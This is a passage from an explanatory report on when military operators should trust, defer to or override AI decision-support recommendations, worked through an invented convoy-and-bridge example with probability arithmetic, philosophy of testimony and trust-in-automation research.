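# Understanding a Machine's Recommendation and Trusting It

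## Two ways to act on a machine's recommendation

A decision-support system is software that gives people information or advice and leaves the action to them. Armed forces use such systems to route supplies, sort intelligence and rank targets. A person can follow the advice because the system gave it or because they judge the reasons behind it to be sound, and they may give the same order either way.

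Two officers, Moss and Ferrer, are each sending a supply convoy to the same town. The same system advises both to take the long road because the bridge on the short one is probably down. The bridge is in fact down, and both convoys take the long road and arrive. Moss followed the advice because the system is usually right, and if a colleague asks him why the detour was a good idea, he can only repeat the message. Ferrer knows that the advice is based on a radar image and a driver's report, and that the delay on the long road is minor compared with driving to a bridge that is down. She can also say when the advice would have been wrong, for instance if the driver had meant a different bridge or if the long road had been much longer.

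On that day there is no difference between them. But suppose the same message arrives a week later, and this time the driver's report is about a crossing ten kilometers upstream. Ferrer might catch the mistake, because she knows there is a driver's report and what it has to be about. Moss can't, because he knows from experience only roughly how often the system fails, not whether it has failed this time.

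With four other convoys to route in the next ten minutes, Moss may do best to follow a system that is nearly always right. Ferrer's way takes longer and can go wrong, because an officer who half understands the reasons may talk herself out of good advice.

### The terms

A *recommendation* is an output that advises an action. It usually rests on a factual claim (the bridge is probably down) and a view of what matters (longer delays are worse). An officer who cares about something other than delay can accept the claim and still reject the advice. The *operator* is the person who receives the recommendation and must act on it, pass it on or reject it, so an analyst who forwards it to a commander is also an operator.

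*Reliance* is acting as the machine advises, whatever one's attitude to the machine. *Trust* is an attitude, the expectation that a source will serve one's purpose when one is uncertain and could be harmed. An officer under orders to follow the routing system relies on it even if he expects its advice to be bad. Another officer may trust the system completely but not rely on it today because her commander has closed the long road it recommends.

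*Deference* is adopting the source's answer because it is the source's, without weighing the reasons oneself. *Judgment* is deciding by weighing the reasons for and against, with the ability to reach a different answer if those reasons were different. An officer who reads the reasons on the screen but would have accepted any others has not exercised judgment. Moss's own reason for accepting the advice is the system's record. That record equally supports whatever the system advises next, whether the long road or the short one, because it is evidence about the system and not about the bridges.

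*Understanding* here always means explanatory understanding, which is grasping why something is the case well enough to say what would follow if the reasons were different. Ferrer understands why the detour is right, which depends on roads, rivers and delays. She could understand this without knowing how the software works. Understanding also comes in degrees. For example, she may see clearly how the driver's report bears on the advice but have only a vague idea of what a radar image can show.

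Moss trusts the system without understanding its recommendation, but an officer can also understand a recommendation without trusting the system. A third officer, Lund, gets the same message from a system that has misrouted him twice this month, and he expects nothing of it. He opens the radar image, calls the driver, checks the distance on the map and concludes that the long road is the right one. He does what the system advised and understands why, but the message only prompted him to check. Instead of trusting the system, he trusts the driver's account and the mapmakers' measurements, which he can question separately.

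### The bridge, with numbers

The rest of this report uses the same invented example, with figures added. Before any news comes in, the chance that the bridge is down is 10%. Then a radar image arrives that looks like a fallen span, followed by a driver's report that the bridge is out. The system combines these and puts the chance at 60%.

The calculation uses odds, which compare the cases in which something is so with the cases in which it is not. A chance of 10% means one case in ten, so one case for and nine against: odds of 1 to 9, or 1/9. Each piece of evidence then has a *likelihood ratio*, which is how many times more probable that evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. The radar image has a ratio of 4.5, meaning that an image like this one turns up 4.5 times as often over a fallen bridge as over a standing one. The driver's report has a ratio of 3. To take account of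 a piece of evidence, one multiplies the odds by its ratio:

1/9 × 4.5 × 3 = 1.5

Odds of 1.5 mean three cases for every two against, and three out of five is 60%. (In general, the chance is the odds divided by one plus the odds, here 1.5/2.5.)

Counting bridges shows why multiplying works. Imagine 1,000 bridges in this situation, of which 100 are down and 900 standing. Suppose that radar gives an image of this kind for 90% of the fallen bridges and 20% of the standing ones, which is one pair of rates with a ratio of 4.5. Suppose also that a driver reports the bridge out at 60% of the fallen ones and, through some confusion, at 20% of those still standing. Keeping only the bridges that fit the evidence so far leaves these:

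| Evidence so far | Bridges down | Bridges standing | Chance that the bridge is down |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Radar image | 90 | 180 | 33% |
| Radar image and driver's report | 54 | 36 | 60% |

Other rates in the same proportions would give the same percentages. The table also shows how much the starting figure matters. Even after a fairly telling radar image, the bridge is still more likely standing than not, because far more bridges stand than fall.

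The multiplication is valid only if the driver's report and the radar image are independent within each group of bridges, fallen and standing. Among fallen bridges, the driver must be equally likely to report a collapse whether the image looks bad or fine, and the same must be true among standing bridges. If someone had shown the driver the image before he made his report, the second multiplication would count much of the same evidence twice, and 60% would be too high.

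To turn the 60% chance that the bridge is down into a recommendation, the system compares the average delay on each route, measured against a clear run on the short road. The detour takes 10 hours longer whether or not the bridge is down. The short road has no delay if the bridge is standing and a 25-hour delay if it is down, since the convoy must turn around and start again. If the chance of a fallen bridge is *p*, the average delay on the short road is 25 × *p* hours, which exceeds 10 once *p* is above 40%. At 60% the average is 15 hours, so the system recommends the detour.

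So the advice to detour doesn't mean that the bridge is down. The system would give it at a 45% chance that the bridge is down, when the bridge is probably still standing. Even at 60%, four in ten convoys will detour unnecessarily, though their commanders will have followed good advice. An operator therefore can't score the system's advice by whether the bridge turned out to be down.

### What there is to grasp

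An operator can judge this recommendation rather than defer to it only if they understand what it depends on, what its evidence doesn't cover, and what would change it.

The recommendation depends on the starting chance of 10%, the two pieces of evidence and their weights, the assumption that the two pieces are independent, and the two costs. An operator who sees only "bridge probably down, detour advised" sees none of these. Even a fuller message might list the radar image and leave out the 25 hours, although the recommendation depends on both.

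The evidence covers less than the advice might suggest. A radar image shows one place at one moment, and engineers may have laid a temporary bridge since. The driver can report only what he saw from where he stood. Neither input concerns the long road, which could be blocked as well. An operator who knows the inputs but has not asked what they leave out will easily assume the long road is clear because no one has reported a problem there.

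The recommendation would change if the chance fell below the 40% threshold, or if the threshold rose above the chance. An operator who has no idea of this cannot tell which new reports justify a call back to the convoy and which she can ignore. She also cannot tell when the calculation no longer fits her problem. For example, if the trucks carry blood that will spoil in twelve hours, average hours lost is the wrong measure.

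### Language models on military staffs

Officers now receive a good deal of this kind of advice from language models, programs that learn from very large amounts of text and write text in reply to requests. Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) reported in March 2026 that Palantir's Maven Smart System used algorithms to find possible targets in satellite and other intelligence data. It also reported that Claude, an Anthropic language model running inside Maven, helped planners sort the information and decide on targets and priorities. Three months later, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, gave an account that is hard to reconcile with this one. According to DefenseScoop's *1.5M people use GenAI.mil, Pentagon CTO says* (2026), he said that specialists draw up target lists "independent of AI", and that AI could advise on when to strike a target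 that someone else has chosen, given the weather and the positions of friendly forces. On either account, the planner receives a recommendation and must decide how to act on it.

Claude's part in this may already be over. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access* that President Trump ordered federal agencies in February to stop using Anthropic's technology by the end of September. According to the same article, the Pentagon's general AI platform, GenAI.mil, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini and has since added ChatGPT and Grok. The two added models handle unclassified work there, much of it paperwork, and the Pentagon lists supply-chain management among the uses.

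Many people use these systems, though officials' counts disagree. In June, Michael said 1.5 million people were using AI every day. In September, another official said that 1.7 million people had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day, and that the most advanced models would also go onto the secret and top-secret networks (Harper, 2026, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*). A day later, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a higher figure. Maven had about 50,000 users in January and more than 100,000 by September (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*), but that count does not show how many use a language model within it. NATO has its own version of Maven, open to everyone in Allied Command Operations. The American colonel in charge of introducing it complained to Forces News, in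 *Melting the frozen middle*, about fellow officers who would rather stick with PowerPoint.

*The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a much-cited 2025 trial at Nellis Air Force Base. An AI system produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators rated 97% of them viable, meaning that the plan could work with the fuel and forces available. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their solutions were rated viable. But a single vendor had cleaned and prepared the data beforehand, and the whole exercise was a two-week sprint. An officer whose headquarters runs on half-filled spreadsheets cannot assume that the software will perform as well there. As of June, the Pentagon had disclosed no error rates or accuracy measures for GenAI.mil, according to The Next Web's *The Pentagon’s AI platform went from 80,000 users to 1.5 million*. A real officer in Moss's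 position who uses that platform and believes it is usually right may have little evidence beyond his own impressions.

The official safeguard is that a person decides. In June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, a set of AI agents that scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the agents will not select or strike targets on their own and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. At a congressional hearing in September, witnesses warned that human approval may not secure human control over decisions that AI has shaped (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Moss and Ferrer would both satisfy a rule that requires approval, because both approved the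 detour.

Three bodies of research bear on the difference between them. Human-factors research on trust in automation studies, largely by experiment, when people rely on machines too much or too little. Philosophical work on explanatory understanding examines what grasping why something is so adds to merely knowing it. The philosophy of testimony, which covers any case of learning something because a source says so, concerns when a source's word is reason enough to believe it. An operator with a message on the screen and a convoy waiting has to settle that question first.

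## Deciding whether the machine's word is enough

People learn most of what they know from others, including their own date of birth and the shape of countries they have never visited. David Hume argued in 1748 that such reports deserve belief only because experience shows that reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view *reductionism*, because it reduces learning from testimony to ordinary inference from past observation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemology of Testimony* sets out the inference. A source reports something. That source, or others like it, has usually been right about such things. So the report is probably true. Moss reasons this way about the routing system, and Hume would accept his reasoning if the record he has in mind is real.

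Thomas Reid took the opposite view in 1764. He argued that if trust in others came from experience, it would be weakest in small children and grow as they learned who is reliable. In fact, children start out believing nearly everything and learn to doubt. Reid concluded that people are right to believe what they hear until they have a reason not to, a position now known as *non-reductionism*. C. A. J. Coady defends it by arguing that nobody could learn a language unless its speakers' reports were mostly true, because learners could not otherwise work out what the words meant. Tyler Burge argues that an intelligible statement presented as true is a sign of a rational source, and that rational sources tend to say what is true.

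Elizabeth Fricker objects that a hearer who believes by default is gullible, and argues that hearers must monitor a speaker for signs of untrustworthiness. Some of Reid's defenders reply that their view can require monitoring too. The two sides then differ mainly over what a hearer may do when there is no sign either way. An operator with a new machine is usually in this position.

Jennifer Lackey, who agrees with Fricker that a hearer needs positive reasons to believe a speaker, imagines an alien who drops a diary written in what looks like English. She thinks the finder would not be justified in believing it, because the finder has no reason to think that the words have their English meanings or that the alien isn't joking. Other philosophers think the finder may believe the diary without such reasons. Either way, the example shows how much a hearer normally knows about human speakers before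 they speak.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) describes a default rule that, under normal conditions, a hearer may accept what a speaker asserts unless there is a special reason to object. For example, someone who asks a stranger the way to a gas station can simply follow the directions. The entry supports this rule with general knowledge about speakers and hearers. People act on such directions and would notice if they were usually wrong. Most strangers have learned to be honest and have no motive to mislead, and being known as a liar damages a person's reputation. Speakers also know that hearers will dismiss anything wildly implausible, so they seldom assert it.

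Little of this carries over to a machine. A language model has no upbringing and no neighbors, and any penalty for false advice falls on the vendor. Because the model learned from human writing, its false sentences tend to sound as plausible as its true ones, so an operator who screens for implausible statements will catch fewer errors. The point most likely to carry over is that people notice failures. But a commander whose convoy takes the detour may never find out whether the bridge was down, so bad advice to detour can go unnoticed for months.

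The encyclopedia also limits its basic cases to speakers with no special expertise and no professional duty to be accurate. A military routing system is very different from the stranger at the roadside, so even a follower of Reid can agree that an operator needs positive reasons to trust the system, because conditions are not normal. Those reasons usually come from people, such as the engineers who measured its error rate or colleagues who have used it for a year. Moss can take their word much as he would take a stranger's directions, though with more care, because more depends on it.

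### Who vouches for the message

Richard Moran thinks both sides leave something out. On his *assurance view*, a speaker who tells someone something supplies evidence and also assures them that it is true, in effect adding "take my word for it". *Epistemic Authority* (Jäger, 2022) explains that this assurance is supposed to relieve the hearer of the need to check and allow the hearer to pass any challenge back to the speaker. In an example of Kant's, a man who packs a suitcase to make an onlooker think he is leaving has supplied misleading evidence, but if he says "I am leaving", he has also given his word.

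It is doubtful that a machine can testify as a speaker does. Sanford Goldberg holds that relying on an instrument such as a clock differs in kind from relying on a speaker, because only the speaker is a knower, with beliefs that can be well or badly founded. Ori Freiman and Boaz Miller propose a middle category, *quasi-testimony*, for outputs that people receive much like a speaker's words, although no one with moral standing produced them. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, is less concerned with what to call these outputs. Some theories of expert authority require beliefs and an intention to communicate. Since some AI systems already seem to serve as authorities, Lange counts this requirement against the theories.

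For an operator, the label matters less than whom they can question. In the bridge example, the driver vouched for what he saw, and Lund could call him. A test officer may vouch for the system's record. But nobody vouches for the 60%, because the driver doesn't know how much weight his report received and the test officer has never heard of this bridge. A language model will respond to a challenge with more text, but that text isn't in itself an assurance, and it may not even describe what the output depended on. So the routing message is best treated as an instrument reading that contains a person's testimony. To rely on it, an operator needs evidence about the instrument and the usual support for testimony, including someone to question.

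The gap matters most when an analyst passes a recommendation on. Lackey (2018), in *Experts and Peer Disagreement*, describes a cancer specialist, Matilda, who was off duty when a patient's scans came back. A very competent colleague has time to tell her only the diagnosis, pancreatic cancer, and not the results behind it, and she passes the diagnosis on to the patient. Lackey grants that Matilda may know the diagnosis is right, but thinks she should not assert it flatly as an expert, because an expert has to be able to answer questions about her judgment and Matilda can't. An intelligence analyst who forwards a system's conclusion as his own assessment is in the same position. The commander takes it as an expert's word and assumes that someone could defend it. If the analyst instead writes that the conclusion is the system's and that he has not examined the grounds for it, he claims no more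 than he can support.

### Following advice takes more than believing a claim

The discussion so far concerns belief, but a recommendation is about what to do. Bennett (2022), in *Judging Expert Trustworthiness*, separates *epistemic trust*, which is believing something because a source says so, from *recommendation trust*, which is believing that one should do something because a source says so. He describes a 43-year-old woman with breast cancer who accepts everything her doctor tells her about the disease and the possible treatments. The doctor then recommends surgery, radiation and chemotherapy. The chemotherapy would mean months of severe side effects, and she has recently divorced and gone back to work. She may suspect that the doctor has underrated how much the job matters to her, or has considered only the risk to her health. She can reasonably believe all the facts and still decline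 the advice.

Bennett allows that a doctor who would choose differently for himself can still give good advice if he understands the patient's values and bases his advice on them. Similarly, a routing system can give a convoy good advice without caring about anything, as long as someone has entered the right priorities. The system in the bridge example minimizes average delay, so it could have a perfect record on bridges and still give bad advice to a convoy carrying blood that will spoil. The priorities that matter are also mostly the commander's, and the officer may know them only from an order written before the bridge was in question.

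Some familiar signs of a trustworthy source therefore become weaker when the source gives advice. Elizabeth Anderson has proposed that laypeople judge experts by their credentials, their honesty, how they answer objections, and whether other experts agree with them. Bennett finds that honesty and good answers still count in favor of advice. Credentials and consensus mostly show that experts know their field, but give a layperson little evidence of whether they understand what matters to others. If three routing systems all recommend the detour, it may be because they all minimize average delay.

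### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Suppose an operator has good grounds to trust a system and also has some evidence of her own. Joseph Raz, writing about political authority, and Linda Zagzebski, who extended his idea to belief, hold that an authority's verdict should *pre-empt* a person's own reasons, which means that it replaces them. Zagzebski's model is a driver at a red light. He may be in a hurry and may fear a fine, but if he accepts the authority of the law, he stops because the light is red. He is still aware of the other considerations, but they play no part in his decision. According to a review of her book *Epistemic Authority* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews*, Zagzebski allows that an object or even a strategy can be an authority, so her view does not exclude a machine.

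Jäger retells a story that raises some doubt about the pre-emption view. The philosopher Józef Bocheński was training as a pilot when his instructor told him to plan a long flight. After careful calculation, he decided to pass A at 9,500 feet and go on to B. The instructor called this nonsense, prescribed 5,500 feet and a route through C and D, gave no reason, and took off. Bocheński followed him. If pre-emption is right, he should also have stopped giving his own calculations any weight. On *total-evidence* views, he should have treated the instructor's verdict as strong evidence but still weighed his own reasons, because the instructor might never have considered them.

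Jäger, Lackey and Katherine Dormandy defend versions of the second view. Dormandy argues from cases in which sources agree. Suppose a villager tells Ferrer that the river washed away the bridge, and the system then reports that the bridge is probably down. Under pre-emption, she would drop the villager's story and rely on the system alone. But the two together support the conclusion better than the system does by itself, provided the villager's story is not already among the system's inputs. Keeping the story would also leave her with some evidence if the system turned out to be faulty.

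Lackey argues that nobody should ever pre-empt, which means letting an authority's word replace all of one's other reasons. She asks how a person who did this could find any of the authority's statements absurd. Zagzebski answers that a patient whose doctor prescribes 4,000 pills an hour may stop regarding the doctor as an authority. Lackey replies that the patient can recognize the absurdity only by weighing the prescription against what else they know, which pre-emption rules out. A person who pre-empts also can't choose between two authorities who disagree, since they may not weigh one verdict against the other. Lackey adds that someone who has ignored all other evidence for years will have almost nothing to go on if they lose faith in the authority. A headquarters would face the same problem as soon as its routing system went offline.

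Jäger is more moderate and allows that pre-emption is sometimes appropriate, for example when the hearer knows nothing about the matter and the authority is known to be highly reliable. Moss, with four more convoys to route in ten minutes, is close to that situation, at least if he has good evidence of the system's reliability.

### When an override pays

The main argument for pre-emption is that it gets better results. Raz considers a person who first makes up their own mind and then gives the authority's view some extra weight. When the extra weight brings them around to the authority's answer, they do as well as the authority does. Otherwise they keep their own answer, with their own higher rate of error, so they would do best to follow the authority every time. Zagzebski cites experiments on guessing. If a light flashes green 75% of the time and red the rest, rats learn to always choose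 green and are right 75% of the time. People tend to guess green on only about three-quarters of the trials, so they are right 62.5% of the time (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25).

One can test the argument on a machine that chooses between two answers, such as "down" and "standing", and is right in 90 cases out of 100. With only two options, reversing an answer corrects it if it was wrong and makes it wrong if it was right. If an operator reverses 12 of the 100 answers, 8 of them wrong and 4 right, her score is 90 + 8 − 4 = 94, which is better than the machine's. If she had picked the 12 at random, one in ten would have been wrong on average, and her expected score would be 90 + 1.2 − 10.8, or about 80.

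A third operator works out every case himself and is right 70% of the time. If his mistakes are independent of the machine's, then in 100 cases he gets right 7 of the 10 that the machine gets wrong, but he also gets wrong 27 of the 90 that it gets right.

| What the operator does | Machine errors corrected | Right answers spoiled | Right out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the machine | 0 | 0 | 90 |
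| Makes 12 well-aimed overrides | 8 | 4 | 94 |
| Makes 12 overrides at random | 1.2 | 10.8 | 80.4 |
| Overrides whenever he disagrees | 7 | 27 | 70 |

The last row shows that Raz's argument is partly sound. The operator and the machine disagree in 34 cases, and the machine is right in 27 of them. If the operator knows only that he and the machine disagree about a case, he should defer to the machine every time.

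The second row is Lackey's answer to Raz, which is that a person could do better than the authority by following it except when they know it is wrong or when its statement is highly doubtful. Overrides help exactly when more than half of them fall on errors. If a share *q* of *n* overrides falls on errors, the operator gains *nq* right answers and loses *n*(1 − *q*), so the score changes by *n*(2*q* − 1).

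The machine errs in one case out of ten, so before the operator looks at anything, the odds that a given answer is wrong are 1 to 9. For an answer she overrides to be more likely wrong than right, whatever prompts her to override must be more than nine times as common when the machine is wrong as when it is right. In the example, she overrode 8 of the 10 wrong answers (80%) and 4 of the 90 right ones (4.4%), a likelihood ratio of 18. That would not be enough against a machine that is right in 99 cases out of 100, because the ratio would have to exceed 99. If a software upgrade makes the machine more accurate, acting on a hunch that used to be reliable enough may therefore do harm, even though the hunch is no less reliable than before.

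The threshold of one half also holds only if both kinds of mistake are equally harmful. If spoiling a right answer does three times as much harm as correcting a wrong one does good, more than three-quarters of the overrides must be of wrong answers. With more than two options, the required share is higher still, since an operator can reject one wrong answer and choose another.

Lackey also recommends following the authority unless one is *certain* that it is wrong. Whether this helps depends on how often such certainty is correct. Someone who only feels certain that the machine is wrong may be mistaken most of the time, and that feeling can be the same as actually knowing.

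Defenders of pre-emption can reply to the second row that if the operator can pick out the machine's errors, she is better placed than the machine in those cases, so it was never an authority for her there. This saves the principle but makes it nearly useless to her. She still has to find out which cases those are, and she can do so only by continuing to use her own evidence.

### More information or better weighing

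An operator who is worse than the machine overall may still be able to correct it. Ned Hall distinguishes two kinds of expert. A *database expert* deserves deference because they have more information, and an *analyst expert* because they are better at judging how one fact bears on another. A good meteorologist may be both, but an expert can be one without being the other, and it matters which kind a machine resembles.

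Suppose the routing system weighs evidence better than Ferrer does, but it has not received a report that an engineer has just given her about a temporary bridge laid that morning. She should enter the report and see what the system then recommends, because this combines her information with its skill. If she simply overrode the original advice, she might give the news too much weight, and if she followed that advice, she would leave the news out altogether. Now suppose the system has hundreds of reports that she has not seen, but interprets them poorly and sometimes attaches one to the wrong bridge. Then she should want the reports more than the recommendation, so that she can weigh them herself, which she cannot do if the screen shows only "detour advised".

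### Lange's four grounds, and an operator who cannot apply them all

Lange takes the dispute over pre-emption to AI and comes down on the side of total evidence. He thinks that the usual objections to pre-emption become stronger when the authority is a machine. A system with an impressive record can seem infallible, and users may assume that it has already taken their own reasons into account. People who are out of their depth often hesitate or contradict themselves, and Lange argues that AI systems give no such warning. (Language models do often write that they are unsure. The difficulty is to find out whether they write it more often when they are wrong.)

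His rule is that a user should withhold or reconsider deference on any of four grounds:

- the claim lies outside the domain for which the system has been validated;
- there is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors;
- a comparably reliable human or AI authority disagrees;
- the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

If none of the grounds applies, the user defers, and any weaker reasons the user has make no difference to the outcome. This makes the rule closer to pre-emption than its name suggests.

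Moss can apply parts of this rule without understanding anything about the detour. If the developers validated the system only on fixed road bridges and the message concerns a pontoon bridge, he can find the mismatch by checking a list of validated bridge types. The list won't help if the message leaves out the detail that doesn't match, for instance that the radar image dates from the middle of a flood. Whoever keeps the logs can also warn him about recurring errors. But a useful warning will be specific. If the warning is that the system gives too much weight to drivers' reports made at night, Moss can use it only if he knows that tonight's advice depends on such a report.

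A disagreement is easier to notice. If an experienced route planner insists that the short road is open, Moss can see the conflict without knowing anything about bridges, and the planner's record may show whether her word counts for as much as the system's. It is less clear what he should do next. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma, 2026) examines an invented case of this sort. A 75-year-old with a history of internal bleeding has a small blood clot in the lung. A well-tested system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, but an experienced doctor prefers to give none and watch the patient closely. Clinical guidelines do not settle the matter. The system can draw on the outcomes of many similar patients, while the doctor has listened to the patient, who is afraid of bleeding after a bad experience with the same drugs.

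Pozzi and colleagues object to rules that the doctor should always defer, always overrule or always ask another doctor. They point out that both sides may be wrong or each partly right, and that the disagreement can be informative. It might prompt the doctor to ask whether the system took the bleeding history into account. Moss could ask the planner a similar question and learn that she has heard about a repair, but he would then need some idea of what the repair means for the advice.

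The ground of independent reasons also requires this, and Moss has real difficulty meeting it. Suppose a mechanic mentions that engineers have been at the river since dawn. To know whether the system already took this into account, Moss must know what information it used. To know whether it matters, he must know that the advice depends on the bridge being impassable and that engineers might have made it passable. Ferrer knows both. Moss could learn what information the system used from a list of its inputs, but he couldn't learn from any record of its past performance whether the engineers' presence matters.

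An operator who understands a little may have the opposite problem. Almost anyone can think of something that a system plausibly did not consider, but the arithmetic of overrides shows that such a thought is rarely a good enough reason to reverse a reliable answer. Lange advises users only to withhold or reconsider deference, not to reverse the answer. A convoy commander who withholds deference still has to choose a road or accept a delay while someone calls the driver. If there is time for the call, a doubt too weak to justify an override may still justify calling.

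Lange concedes that few current AI systems will easily qualify as authorities in his sense. They would have to be consistently accurate in their domain, be checked continually and give users a way to notice when one of the four grounds applies. He thinks narrow medical imaging systems can come close after rigorous clinical testing. Moss can apply the rule only as far as other people have prepared lists and warnings for him, so he should defer only if someone has tested the system on cases like his and can tell him how often it was wrong.

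## Checking that trust is warranted

An operator can follow a machine where it performs badly or reject it where it performs well. In 1997 the human-factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley called the first failure *misuse* and the second *disuse*, and distinguished both from *use*, the operator's choice to switch a machine on or off. Lee and See's widely cited review *Trust in automation* (2004) gives examples of both failures. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automatic navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for at least a day before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost much of their benefit.

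Lee and See, who define trust essentially as it was defined earlier, trace such failures partly to trust that doesn't fit the machine. They say trust in a machine can rest on its *performance*, *process* or *purpose*. Performance is what the machine does, including its record. Process is how it works, and whether its methods suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the operator is using it for that. Moss's trust in the routing system rests on performance alone. Research on trust between people suggests that trust with a single basis is fragile. After two bad detours, Moss has no other reason to trust the system. But an officer who knows that it reads radar images poorly when rivers are high can attribute both failures to the spring floods and still trust it in August.

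Lee and See also use three terms to describe how well trust fits a machine. *Calibration* is the match between the level of trust and what the machine can do. *Resolution* is how much trust changes as the machine's capability changes. If the system is right 60% of the time in floods and 95% in dry weather, and Moss always expects something between 85% and 90%, his resolution is poor even if his average is about right. *Specificity* is whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. An officer may trust the system's distances more than its reading of radar images, and trust the whole system less tonight because the radar feed keeps dropping out.

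A general willingness to trust machines does not seem to stop people from noticing when they fail. Lee and See cite a 1993 experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency about automation caught 53.4% of an automated system's failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, while low scorers caught 18.7%. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the particular machine, but say this needs more research.

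### Trust with the right cause

Trust can match a machine's ability by accident. Suppose Moss trusts the system because its maps are crisp and its screen never freezes. He expects it to be right nine times in ten, and it is. If a software update halved its accuracy without changing the display, he would still expect it to be right nine times in ten. Jacovi, Miller and colleagues call this kind of trust unwarranted in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2020). They cite a 2018 study of a clinical tool whose interface could raise doctors' confidence without significantly raising their accuracy.

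They call trust *warranted* if it is caused by the system's trustworthiness, meaning its ability to keep to a stated "contract", such as identifying fallen bridges correctly. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) adopts this definition and likewise allows that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

Jacovi and colleagues propose measuring how much people trust a system, making the system better or worse, and then measuring their trust again. The more their trust changes, the more of it is warranted. A headquarters is unlikely to make its own software worse for a test, but Moss can ask how he would know if the system had become worse last month. If nobody would tell him and no convoy commander ever reports back, his trust would stay the same. It may have been warranted when he read the test report, because worse results would have lowered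 it. But with each month without news, his trust depends less on how well the system works now.

Warranted trust can be intrinsic or extrinsic. *Intrinsic* trust comes from seeing how a system reasons and finding that it reasons as it should. The user must understand the system's actual reasoning and have some idea of what good reasoning on the subject looks like. A layperson who reads a short, clear procedure for a specialist medical decision gains no intrinsic trust, because he can't tell whether the procedure is good. Explanations are meant to help users judge a system's reasoning, but experiments show that they can also increase reliance on bad advice. *Extrinsic* trust comes from a system's record in tests or in use, much as patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. Jacovi and colleagues describe it as essentially trust in the evaluation, so it is only as good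 as the tests.

Some philosophers would object that nobody trusts a routing system at all. Annette Baier argued in 1986 that trust differs from mere reliance because it can be betrayed, not just disappointed. Kant's neighbors could set their clocks by his daily walk, but if he had overslept, he would have disappointed them without betraying them. Katherine Hawley proposed in 2014 that to trust someone to do something is to believe that they have a commitment to do it and to rely on them to meet that commitment. Distrust also presupposes a commitment, so an officer who doesn't count on his sergeant to lend him a jacket doesn't distrust the sergeant if the sergeant never offered. On this view, an operator can choose whether to rely on a machine but can't trust or distrust it, because a machine has no commitments.

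Jacovi and colleagues keep the word "trust" because people attribute intentions to AI systems and can feel betrayed by them. They make the developer responsible for ensuring that the system keeps to its contract.

An operator needs the same evidence about error rates whether one calls the attitude trust or reliance, but the distinction affects whom the operator can hold to account. Only people can make promises, and a vendor who has promised "reliable route advice" has promised much less than one who has stated an error rate for a given kind of bridge. An officer who ignores the distinction and thinks of the system as a committed colleague may also assume that it would have mentioned a problem with the long road, as a good colleague would, when it reports only what its designers built it to report.

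### What to check before relying on a record

To rely on a system's record, an operator needs to know how the system did on cases like the current one, what kinds of mistakes it makes, what has changed since the tests, and who vouches for the results.

Consider a simpler system that only answers "down" or "standing". Testers try it on 1,000 bridges and then sort the results by the state of the river:

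| State of the river | Bridges tested | Right answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 900 | 840 | 93% |
| In flood | 100 | 60 | 60% |
| All bridges | 1,000 | 900 | 90% |

The vendor can truthfully advertise 90% accuracy, but the system is right only 60% of the time for an officer who works through the spring floods. If only half of her bridges are over flooded rivers, she should expect about 77%. The overall figure depends on the mix of cases the testers chose, so it can be correct for that mix and still not match the accuracy any officer gets.

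Sorting results more finely leaves fewer cases in each group. If the testers had tested the system on only ten bridges in floods and it had been right about six, its true success rate in floods could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to over 80%. An operator should therefore ask how many cases were tested as well as what share the system got right.

The kinds of mistakes can matter more than their number. Suppose that 20 of the 100 bridges in floods are down and the system identifies all of them. It also answers "down" for 40 of the 80 standing bridges, because high water gives them a broken outline on radar. The system is then right 60 times out of 100. Its "standing" answers are always correct, but "down" is correct only 20 times out of 60. With a one-in-three chance of a fallen bridge, the average delay on the short road is 8.3 hours (25 ÷ 3), compared with 10 for the detour. So if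 average delay is all that matters, an officer who receives the answer "down" during a flood should send her convoy by the short road. She could not have reached that conclusion from the 90% and 60% accuracy figures alone.

Test results also go out of date. A vendor may update the software, or the army may buy a different radar. An enemy who learns that drivers' reports influence the recommendation can arrange for false ones. A platform such as GenAI.mil offers several language models, so the whole system may change at once, and a success rate measured on one model is not evidence about another.

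Few operators can check any of this for themselves, so they depend on whoever did. Jacovi and colleagues point out that an expert who assesses a system may run no risk if it fails. A vendor's tester may even gain from a favorable result. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a report by the advocacy group ARI, calls for certification before the military awards a contract. It argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, which operators can do little about once a system is in the field. Certification would give the military and Congress shared evidence of where a system can be trusted and where it is most likely to fail. Knowing the likely failures is more useful to an operator than knowing that the system passed, provided someone shares that information.

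### What calibration leaves open

Suppose the checks all turn out well, and the original routing system's percentages are perfectly calibrated. Of the bridges it gives a 60% chance of being down, exactly 60% are down. In the earlier count, 90 bridges had both a bad radar image and a driver's report, and 54 of them were down. Suppose that in 18 of these cases the driver was talking about a different bridge. His report is then no evidence, and the radar image alone leaves a one-in-three chance that the bridge is down, so 6 of the 18 are down. Of the other 72, 48 are down, which is two in three.

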